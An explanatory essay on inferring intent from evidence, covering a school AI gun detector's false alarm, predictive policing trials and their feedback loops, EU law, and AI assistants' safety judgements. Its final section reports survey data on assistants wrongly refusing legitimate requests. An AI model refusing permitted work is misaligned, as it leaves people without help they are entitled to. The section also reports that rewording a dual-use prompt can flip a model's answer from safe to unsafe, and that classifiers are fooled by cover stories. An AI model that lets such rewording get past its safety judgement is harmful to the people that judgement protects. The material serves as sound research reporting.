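- **7:04 p.m.** The system sends an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
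- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The police therefore came 17 minutes after the people responsible had decided that there was no threat. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They made the four students kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

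An investigative report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, as quoted by The Banner, said that "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle" triggered the alert, and that the system had not identified the bag itself as a threat. Allen was holding an item near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle, and it extended slightly beyond his fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflective surface also contributed.

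This complicates the district's statement that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals". The software used Allen's posture as evidence of what he was holding, though it didn't estimate what he meant to do. People often hold phones, wallets and snacks near their hips, so the posture is weak evidence of a gun. Even a gun would have been evidence only of capability, so the police would still have had to work out his intent.

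The inspector general also examined why the cancellation failed. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. According to the report, zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody gave them attendance records.

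The district's review reached the right answer within two minutes, but the alert had also gone to the police by a separate route that bypassed the review, and this led to the harm. Omnilert's staff had checked the image earlier and missed the error. A company spokesman told The Banner that they verified and forwarded the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held". A person looking at the same misleading image as the software can easily make the same mistake, so the staff's check was not independent of the software's.

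### What the Omnilert figures measure

The students say in their lawsuit that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

If the last two figures describe the same set of detections, out of every 10,000 objects that the software flagged, the monitoring staff dismissed 9,600 and forwarded 400, and fewer than 4 of those required the police. Avoiding false alarms therefore depends mostly on human reviewers, which is a risk if they have too much to check.

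The figures don't measure how often the software's alerts were wrong. According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Software that flags a realistic toy gun has done roughly what its designers wanted, even though the alert may not require the police. And when someone did notify the police, the case didn't necessarily involve a real gun.

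They also don't give the false positive rate. Calculating it would require the number of harmless people or objects that the cameras recorded. With thousands of cameras running every day, that number must be enormous, so the false positive rate could be tiny even if nearly every alert is false.

None of the figures measures sensitivity either, because they count only what the system flagged and leave out any guns it missed. The 90% score applies to one image, and one wrong answer can't show whether the scores are generally reliable. If they were well calibrated, one in ten alerts with that score would be wrong, but checking this would require the records of all alerts with similar scores. A probability tested on a set of images with many guns can also be far too high in a school where guns are rare.

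The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias" against Allen, who is Black, because it considers moving objects and not race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, for example if its cameras show them less clearly. Testing for this would require comparing error rates across different groups of students. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part, and asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white.

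Omnilert said the system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. The district also defended the initial alert but acknowledged that staff mishandled the cancellation. It said that the inspector general's report confirmed its own review and that its several layers of security protect students. A county councilman who had asked for a review said the district and the police had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent harm. The district retrained its administrators in November 2025 and agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

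The defence describes the design fairly. A detector that forwards doubtful images to a person will produce false alarms, which a good reviewer can make harmless. But the design also includes the messages people receive and what they do with them. On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them.

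### The alleged miss at Antioch High School

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its detector allegedly missed. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student alleges that the detector was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert failed to explain adequately how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit the system.

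No court has ruled on these claims, and a single miss can't show how often the system misses guns. But the two cases illustrate how hard it is to choose an alert threshold. No threshold would help if the gun never comes into view. A lower one might catch a gun that is far away or partly hidden, but it would also produce more alerts about students holding something near their hips.

### Trials in London and Paris

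For about a year from October 2022, Transport for London tested software on live camera footage from Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The software was meant to detect events such as fare evasion, people on the tracks, weapons and aggression. It sometimes flagged children following their parents through the ticket gates as fare evaders. It also had trouble distinguishing folding bicycles, which the Underground allows, from ordinary ones.

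Aggression was even harder to detect. The developers had too few examples to train a detector, so they used raised arms as a substitute. The software could recognize that posture, but not the purpose behind it. Someone may raise their arms because they are about to hit another passenger, or for many harmless reasons, such as waving to a friend.

France allowed a similar experiment for the 2024 Paris Olympics, covering eight types of event and excluding facial recognition. The committee that evaluated it for the government reported in January 2025 that results varied widely with the type of event, the place and the position of the cameras. The software did fairly well at detecting people who entered a closed area or moved in the wrong direction. Its results for crowd density were uneven because it had difficulty counting people when there were too many. It did poorly on fires, falls and abandoned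 objects, and could mistake ordinary equipment for abandoned luggage.

The successes in Paris mostly involved events that an operator can define by position and direction. A person is either inside the closed area or outside it, whatever their intent. But whether an unattended bag is a threat depends on its owner's intent, because the bag is harmless if the owner is buying coffee nearby and means to come back.

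## What predictive policing shows about inference from records

Location and posture show what a person is doing now. Predictive policing uses years of police records of people's past actions to estimate where crime will happen next or who will take part in it.

Some predictive policing programs forecast where crime is likely. They mainly use the date, type and address of past crimes to produce a short list of small areas for officers to patrol. Other programs rank people, using arrests, injuries and associates to produce scores or a list of names. A wrong forecast about a street mostly wastes patrol time, though anyone there may get more attention from the police, whereas a wrong score can affect one person for years.

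Neither kind of input records intent. A place has no intent, and an arrest record shows only what an officer suspected someone of doing. Both kinds of program rely on the assumption that whatever produced the old records will also produce new crimes.

### Forecasting places

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a program that borrows its formula from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. The program divides a police area into squares 150 metres wide and calculates an expected crime rate for each:

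λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days. Each crime in the square, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary increase that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 expected crimes a day at first and half as much after a week. The program ranks the squares and puts the top 20 for each 12-hour shift on a map.

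A test in Kent, England, compared the program with a police analyst for 58 days in early 2013. Nobody sent the forecasts to patrol officers, so the test measured only accuracy. The analyst spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders and recent crimes, then placed the same number of boxes as the program. In Maidstone, 9.8% of crimes fell in the program's boxes and 6.8% in the analyst's. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. Random boxes would have caught about 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because much of the area is countryside.

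The program therefore extracted real information from the records, and most of it seems to have been about places with long-standing problems. In another test by Mohler and colleagues, in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of the program's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days.

### What a hit rate measures

"Hit rate" can mean either the share of crimes that fall inside a forecast box (sensitivity), which Mohler and colleagues report, or the share of boxes in which a crime occurs (positive predictive value). The two can differ enormously, as they did in Plainfield, New Jersey.

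Plainfield's police bought forecasts from Geolitica, a company formerly called PredPol, but officials said they rarely, if ever, used them to direct patrols, so the city was a convenient place to check the forecasts' accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares them with crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted box during the predicted shift. The reporters left out the 129 predictions for which an officer had visited the box, in case the visit prevented a crime.

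| Type of crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Predictions that came true | Crimes that a prediction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 0.6% | 14% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 0.1% | 7% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | under 0.5% | 10% |

The Markup's companion article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), reports that fewer than 100 predictions across all types matched a crime.

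The success rate was below half a percent largely because the base rate was low, as it is for any rare event. No forecaster could have scored well on this measure. Geolitica issued 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. Even if every one of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The share of crimes caught is more informative. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about 6 square miles. On average, about 10 robbery-and-assault boxes were active at any moment and covered roughly 2% of the city, so random boxes would have caught about 2% of those crimes, compared with the software's 14%. For burglary, random boxes would have caught about 4%, compared with the software's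 7%.

A forecast can beat chance and still not be useful, because officers already know a good deal about where crime happens. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. It also quotes Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using the software. She wrote in 2019 that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

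Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's questions. Wired had recently reported that the company would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the prediction model's source code.

### Whether patrols reduce crime

A hit rate measures how often crime occurs where a program predicts it. The effect of a patrol is the difference between the crime that occurs with the patrol and the crime that would have occurred without it. An accurate forecast doesn't prevent crime if officers have no useful response to it. If a patrol prevents a burglary that the program correctly forecast, the forecast will look wrong.

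In Southwest Division, 4.7% of crimes fell in the program's boxes on days when officers did not have its map, compared with 3.9% on days when they patrolled the boxes. The drop could mean that patrols worked or that the forecasts got worse, and it is small enough to be chance. In Plainfield, officers visited the boxes for 81 predictions of robbery, assault or burglary, and no matching crime followed, but at the success rates of the other predictions, less than one such crime would be expected anyway.

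Measuring the effect of patrols therefore requires a comparison group. Mohler and colleagues ran a trial with one in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for a combined 510 days. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the program's map or an analyst's map. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders asked them to spend their free time in the boxes on the map and let them choose their tactics.

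The best-known result is that patrols using the program's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues derived this figure from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing program days with analyst days. On program days, 1,000 extra minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58. On analyst days, the estimated reduction was a little less than half as large and not statistically significant.

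There are two reasons to treat the 7.4% with caution. The draw did not determine how long officers spent in the boxes. They had more free time when fewer emergency calls came in, so a quiet day could have both more patrolling and less crime. The difference between the program's estimate and the analysts' estimate is also well within the margin of error.

Crime counts were nearly the same on program days and analyst days. In Foothill Division, 346 crimes occurred on the 62 program days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. So the trial is good evidence that the program forecast crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that it prevented more crime. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisors, which is another reason to want independent trials.

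*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, RAND, 2014) describes an experiment that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran in 2012. Police staff divided each district into cells 400 feet wide. They used past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each cell over the next month. The map showed cells above 40% in orange and cells above 60% in red. Three districts used these maps, while three matched districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations.

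Hunt and colleagues found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The police also departed from the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep tactics consistent, and the hours officers worked on the programme fell by more than 60% from start to finish.

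During the first four months, when officers worked the most hours, property crime in two of the forecast districts was 35% lower than in their comparison districts. The difference disappeared when officers worked fewer hours. The same commander ran both districts, assigned a dedicated sergeant to the work and selected officers with particular skills. The third district saw no significant change. The RAND researchers could not determine whether the tactics or the hours explained the difference. The maps alone probably don't explain it, because all three districts had them.

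Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked what officers should do with a forecast once they have it. A program called HunchLab picked three blocks in each police district for every eight-hour shift. It could use past crimes, the density of bus stops and schools, household incomes and the time of year, among other inputs. The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five:

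- Officers in one group heard about the blocks at roll-call.
- Another group also sent a marked police car to patrol them.
- Another sent an unmarked car instead.
- The control group had no access to the forecasts.

The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015 and then, after a new random draw, violent crime for three months. With marked cars, the expected number of property crimes in and around the chosen blocks was 31% lower than in the control group. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the data were compatible with anything from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The other two responses had no clear benefit. Violent crimes were too rare for a meaningful result.

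The crime counts were small because the forecast areas were small. The forecast areas in the five control districts had 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31% reduction would have prevented about 21. On about 40% of days, a control district had no property crime during the shift, yet the program still had to choose three blocks. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement made the program less accurate than it would normally be.

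Even a clear success for the marked cars would not have proved the value of the forecasts. The trial had no group in which police sent an extra car to blocks an officer had chosen from experience, so it couldn't separate the benefit of the forecast from that of the car.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2012, the Chicago police began using a model built by the Illinois Institute of Technology to rank individuals. The resulting list became known as the Strategic Subject List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the version that district commanders received in March 2013 in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

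That version estimated how likely someone was to become a homicide victim. It used only two inputs, both from the previous five years of arrests:

- **First-degree links:** people arrested together with the subject who later became homicide victims.
- **Second-degree links:** homicide victims whom the police had arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees.

Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the formula put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. The developers suspected this was partly an artefact of the fitted curve, and capped the score at "500+".

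Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or higher. Police staff then changed the selection using their own intelligence, and the final list had 426 names. About 96% were men and 77% were African American. Their average age at their last arrest was about 23.

Because staff had left some high-scoring people off the list, Saunders and colleagues could compare people on it with similar people who were not. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

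After the list came out, the city had about four fewer homicides a month, but the decline had already begun. When the researchers tested false starting dates up to seven months earlier or later, they found similar drops.

The failure to protect people is unsurprising, because most districts had no real plan for doing so. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Commanders mostly told officers to contact the people on it, on a schedule or if they noticed them. Senior officers sometimes suggested finding ways to detain people on the list for longer.

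The arrests are harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list for leads when they had a shooting to solve. If so, an estimate that a young man was in danger became a reason to suspect him. The resulting arrests would also make the list look like a good predictor of shootings, whether or not the people on it committed more of them.

The model's inputs limited its sensitivity too. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, and only 16% of the victims had any link to an earlier homicide victim, so even perfect use of those links could not have identified the other 84%. A high relative risk can also still be a low absolute risk. Saunders and colleagues note that someone at "very high risk" of involvement in a homicide may have a yearly risk of 1%.

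### How the list grew and ended

Later versions covered vastly more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model now estimated the chance that someone would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. Its inputs included:

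- times the person had been a victim of a shooting, assault or battery
- arrests for violence, weapons or drugs
- the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime
- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- gang affiliation

A successor introduced in January 2019 put people into risk tiers and dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

The score still combined a person's likelihood of being a victim with their likelihood of being an attacker, and neither measures intent. Someone who had been shot twice could score highly for that reason alone, and an officer who saw only the number could not tell whether it described a likely victim or a likely attacker.

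The model scored everyone the Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, even for minor offences. It did not score gunshot victims with no arrests, because victims had no identification number in the police database. The model could therefore miss people it was meant to identify.

The inspector general found that the scores were unreliable. The police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records did not list the person's age at their latest arrest, and some showed criminal activity after the person's death. The model also treated an arrest as proof of guilt, raising a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted them. A person who received a warning visit because of a high score could face harsher charges if arrested later.

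Officers often misunderstood what the score meant. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members. One district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was in a gang. All sworn staff could see the scores, which also went to the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports.

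RAND's evaluation came too late to help, because the police were already using the fifth version of the model, and nobody evaluated versions two to five. The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. When it announced the decision that August, it still didn't have its own copy of the algorithm.

### Britain's homicide prediction research

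In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed a British project that aimed to predict who would commit murder. The Ministry of Justice had first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Documents that Statewatch obtained through freedom of information requests described the use of police data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people.

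According to Statewatch, a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered people without convictions, including victims of domestic abuse, and listed information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. But the ministry said the project used data only on people with at least one conviction. It described the work as research into whether police data could improve existing assessments of people on probation, and said it would publish a report.

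The choice of whom to score affects both the base rate and the fairness of the exercise. Probation officers already have to assess the risk that a convicted person will reoffend, so better data might improve their judgement. A model that also scored victims would extend suspicion to people whom nobody would otherwise assess, as Chicago's list did.

Homicide is so rare that most of the people a model flagged would probably never kill anyone. This might be tolerable if the flag led to more help from a probation officer, but the flag would be a poor reason to send anyone back to prison.

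### How patrols create the records that direct them

Place forecasts can be wrong even when their formula is sound, because patrols affect the records that the forecasts use. Officers record the crimes they discover on patrol, and police then use those records to plan the next patrols. If the police look harder in one district, they will usually find more crime there, even if it has no more than anywhere else.

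Suppose that a city has two districts, North and South, with exactly the same amount of crime. For historical reasons, the database holds 60 crimes from North and 40 from South. The police have 10 patrols a week, and each patrol discovers one crime wherever it goes. The process then runs as follows:

1. The program reads the database and concludes that North has 60% of the crime.
2. The police send 6 patrols to North and 4 to South.
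3. The patrols discover 6 crimes in North and 4 in South.
4. The database now holds 66 crimes from North and 44 from South, so the program again concludes that North has 60% of the crime.

After a year, the database holds 620 crimes, and North's share is still 60%. The estimate is as wrong as it was at the start but appears to have six times as much evidence behind it.

The error grows if the police send every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, but shrinks if victims also report crimes, because their reports don't depend on where the patrols go. The table shows North's share of the records after 52 weeks. In the last column, victims in each district report 10 additional crimes a week.

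| How the police assign patrols | Only crimes found by patrols | With victims' reports |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60% | 52% |
| All to the district with more records | 94% | 66% |

The true share is 50% in every case.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved more general results in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They modelled the database as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and add another ball of the same colour if they discover a crime. When the two crime rates are equal, the eventual mix depends on the starting mix and on luck. When one district has even slightly more crime, the urn eventually fills almost entirely with its colour, so nearly all patrols go there. Reports from victims weaken this effect but don't necessarily remove it.

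Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes discovered in districts that the police were very likely to patrol. In the two-district example, the program could divide each district's discovered crimes by its number of patrols. Six crimes from six patrols and four crimes from four patrols both give a rate of one, which correctly shows that the districts are equal. This works only if police continue to patrol both districts, because a district with no patrols provides no discoveries to reweight.

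Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, looked for the same problem in real records. They applied the algorithm that Mohler and colleagues had published to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and estimated where drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with census data. Estimated drug use was spread fairly widely across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few areas with many Black and low-income residents. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

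In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would lead the police to record 20% more crime in the targeted areas. The algorithm then rated those areas as increasingly likely to have the most crime.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the forecasts. Drug crime is also an especially unfavourable case, because drug users rarely report themselves, so the records depend heavily on where officers search. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report. But victims' reports are also incomplete. The Markup cites a federal finding that only 41% of victims of violent crime reported it to the police in 2019, and that white victims were less likely to report it than Black or Hispanic victims.

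Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They found no significant difference between program days and analyst days in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group. Officers made more arrests in the program's boxes than in the analysts' boxes, but the program's boxes also had more crime. When adjusted for the higher crime, arrests in the program's boxes were lower or unchanged.

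That is direct evidence against the claim that the program made arrests more biased than the existing practice in those divisions. But it doesn't show that either was unbiased, since the analysts also relied on past crime records. Equal shares of arrests are only one measure of fairness, which can conflict with others.

The trial was a poor test for feedback in any case. The police switched between the program's map and the analysts' map from day to day, and every crime they recorded went into the same database. If patrols on program days distorted the records, the distortion would also affect the analysts' maps on later days, so comparing the two maps would not reveal it. Each division took part for less than nine months, and a feedback loop might take years to develop.

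Shreveport shows how such a loop can begin. Officers patrolling the forecast cells stopped and questioned people and recorded the interviews. After several months, the police added the locations of those interviews to the maps that commanders used to choose the next targets. An area could therefore look more important partly because officers had already been there. One command preferred not to return to places its officers had just patrolled, which counteracted this effect.

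### What European law forbids

European Union law treats forecasts about people differently from forecasts about places. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, to predict whether they will commit a crime. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements.

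The article permits AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, provided the human assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. Police may therefore use software to analyse evidence against a suspect whom a witness saw at the scene, but they may not use it to pick a suspect from the population based on his age, address and debts.

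Forecasts of places generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular person. The European Commission took this view in its February 2025 guidelines. The exemption becomes doubtful if the police use a place forecast to score the people who live there.

The word "solely" leaves more room for dispute. Chicago's first list would be a difficult case, because police staff changed the computer's selection using police intelligence. A court would have to decide whether their review added facts about a crime or merely approved a profile. The list also predicted who would be killed, whereas the article covers predictions about who will commit an offence. But some officers apparently treated the people on the list as suspects, so a ban that depends on what a model predicts can fail to cover how the police use the prediction.

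US agencies have continued to extend this kind of inference to new records. According to 404 Media, as quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. A bank record can show that a driver's spending is unusual, but unusual spending has many innocent explanations. If the police record only the stops in which they find something, the files will make the method look more accurate than it is.

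## How AI assistants judge intent from words, images and past chats

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is also a safety gate, because it can answer a request in full, answer part of it or refuse. Unlike a camera or a crime database, it gets most of its evidence from the person it is judging, who chooses the words, picks the photographs and, if the assistant has a memory, took part in the earlier chats. The assistant therefore often receives an explanation of what the person wants, but the explanation may be false.

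### Identical requests from different people

A dual-use request is one that serves both harmless and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives.

In an invented example, 1,000 people send an AI assistant exactly the same question, and one of them means harm. Some questions attract more dangerous users than others, so the topic may be informative, but it can't distinguish between these 1,000 people. Based on the text alone, each has a 0.1% probability of meaning harm. A safety filter that uses only the text must therefore either let the assistant help the dangerous user or turn away the 999 harmless ones, even if the model is more capable.

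Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, that an assistant cannot distinguish hidden intents from identical text alone. They add that it may still have a safe and useful response, such as an explanation that leaves out the dangerous details.

People disagree about what an assistant should do with requests that an ordinary user might send but that could also serve a harmful purpose. Xu and colleagues showed 95 people seven such requests and told them that refusing might turn away normal users and that answering might help malicious ones.

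| Request | Answer | Not sure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers get personal information, to prevent it | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Common scams, to check whether the user's parents fell for one | 54% | 33% | 14% |
| Common gaslighting tactics, to check whether someone is using them on the user | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23% | 42% | 35% |
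| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 10% | 18% | 73% |

Giving a protective reason did not guarantee support. The request with the least support came from a parent who wanted to block pornographic sites. Two-thirds of respondents said an assistant had once refused a request they considered legitimate. This suggests that many people have experienced wrongful refusals, but it doesn't give a false positive rate, because nobody counted the requests that assistants granted.

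### Changing the situation around a request

Researchers can test whether a model uses context by keeping the request the same and changing the context. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with images in *Multimodal Situational Safety*. Their benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,960 pairs of a request and an image, and in half of them the image makes the request unsafe. For example, a question about how to practise running is harmless if the image shows a clear path, but calls for a warning if it shows the edge of a cliff. Of the requests, 1,200 are questions to a chat assistant and 760 are instructions to a household robot.

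The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all its errors were missed dangers. It was right about 95% of the safe chat images and 98% of the safe robot scenes, but it recognised only 43.5% of the unsafe chat images and 13.4% of the unsafe robot scenes. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 19.8% and 3.9% of the unsafe images and scenes, respectively.

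When Zhou and colleagues explicitly asked the models to judge whether the situation was safe, average scores rose, but the models also labeled more of the safe images as dangerous. Another test suggests that the models often missed the decisive detail. In the robot tasks, a two-step system built on Claude was right 62% of the time on its own and 84% of the time when the researchers supplied that detail, such as a knife inside a microwave.

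These results are now out of date. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 195 conversations in which the danger depends on something the user wrote or showed earlier. In one, the user puts raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to prepare a cold tomato dish on the same board, which now looks empty. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the danger properly in 92.7% of conversations and GPT-6 Sol in 92.5%, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 55.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in 2.9%.

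Deng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer, as the judge, so it graded its own answers, but they also compared its verdicts with human ones on 300 conversations. Images were still a weak point, as 14 of the 16 models did better when written descriptions replaced the photographs.

The user in DailySafe always has an innocent goal, and so does the runner at the cliff edge. Both benchmarks therefore test whether a model recognises danger, not whether it recognises malice.

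### Changing the purpose of a request

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 115 tasks that varies the purpose of a request. Each task has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, which ask for the same kind of help in similar detail. Four paraphrases of each dual-use version bring the total to 805 prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the result.

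Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and counted a task as safe only if the model gave a safe answer to all three versions. This is stricter than averaging. A model that is safe on 80% of the prompts of each kind could be safe on 80% of tasks if it fails all three versions of the same tasks, but on only 40% if each failure falls on a different task. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 gave safe answers to all three versions of more tasks.

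They also scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1, with 0 for any unsafe answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these averages because a model can give little useful help with them, but the average on dual-use prompts alone was still only 0.48, mostly because models gave unsafe answers. When a model answered both the dual-use and benign versions of a task safely, its dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower.

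Small changes in wording often changed whether a model's answer was safe. The average model gave safe answers to all five wordings of a dual-use prompt in 53% of cases and unsafe answers to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, it gave safe answers to only some of the wordings. The wordings all had the same meaning and ambiguity, so none added evidence about the user's purpose. A user who gets a cautious answer could therefore sometimes get a dangerous one by rephrasing the request.

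The models were also less consistent when asked for an explanation or help with a fault than when asked for a plan. They may recognise a request for step-by-step instructions as risky more easily than a question about why something doesn't work, even though answers to both can help an attacker.

The malicious prompts state or strongly imply a harmful purpose, so the benchmark measures how well a model responds when the user reveals that purpose. A real attacker has good reason to send the dual-use version instead.

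### Training a classifier to state the purpose

Developers also use separate safety classifiers to label requests as safe or harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a classifier works better if it learns to describe what the user wants. To build their dataset, AIMS, they took 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to label, with estimated probabilities of harm between 35% and 65%. For each prompt, annotators wrote a sentence about the user's intent and judged whether it was harmful.

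The most successful method used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score. The classifier reasoned about the request, stated the intent and then gave its label. Its score was a product of four parts:

R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

The score is the product of parts that measure whether the answer has the right format, the label is correct, the stated intent is a reasonable length, and that intent agrees with the annotator's description. A wrong label therefore makes the whole score zero.

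Ferrao and colleagues measured the results with F1, which combines sensitivity (S) and positive predictive value (P):

F1 = 2SP / (S + P)

Average F1 across five benchmarks rose from 0.818 when training rewarded only the format and label to 0.836 when it also rewarded the length and accuracy of the stated intent. This gain was small and uneven, with F1 rising on three benchmarks and falling on two. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training. Both trained versions had to state an intent, so the difference between them measures the value of rewarding a good description. With a simpler training method, a classifier that wrote the intent before the label clearly outperformed one that gave only the label.

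An analysis of a simpler version's errors shows why a stated intent can help. On two test sets, about two-thirds of the errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often because its description of the intent repeated the prompt's cover story. In other cases, it described a harmless purpose correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of alarming words. Depending on the test set, at least one of three improved versions corrected 66% to 73% of the errors. The roughly 30% that none of the three corrected included dual-use requests.

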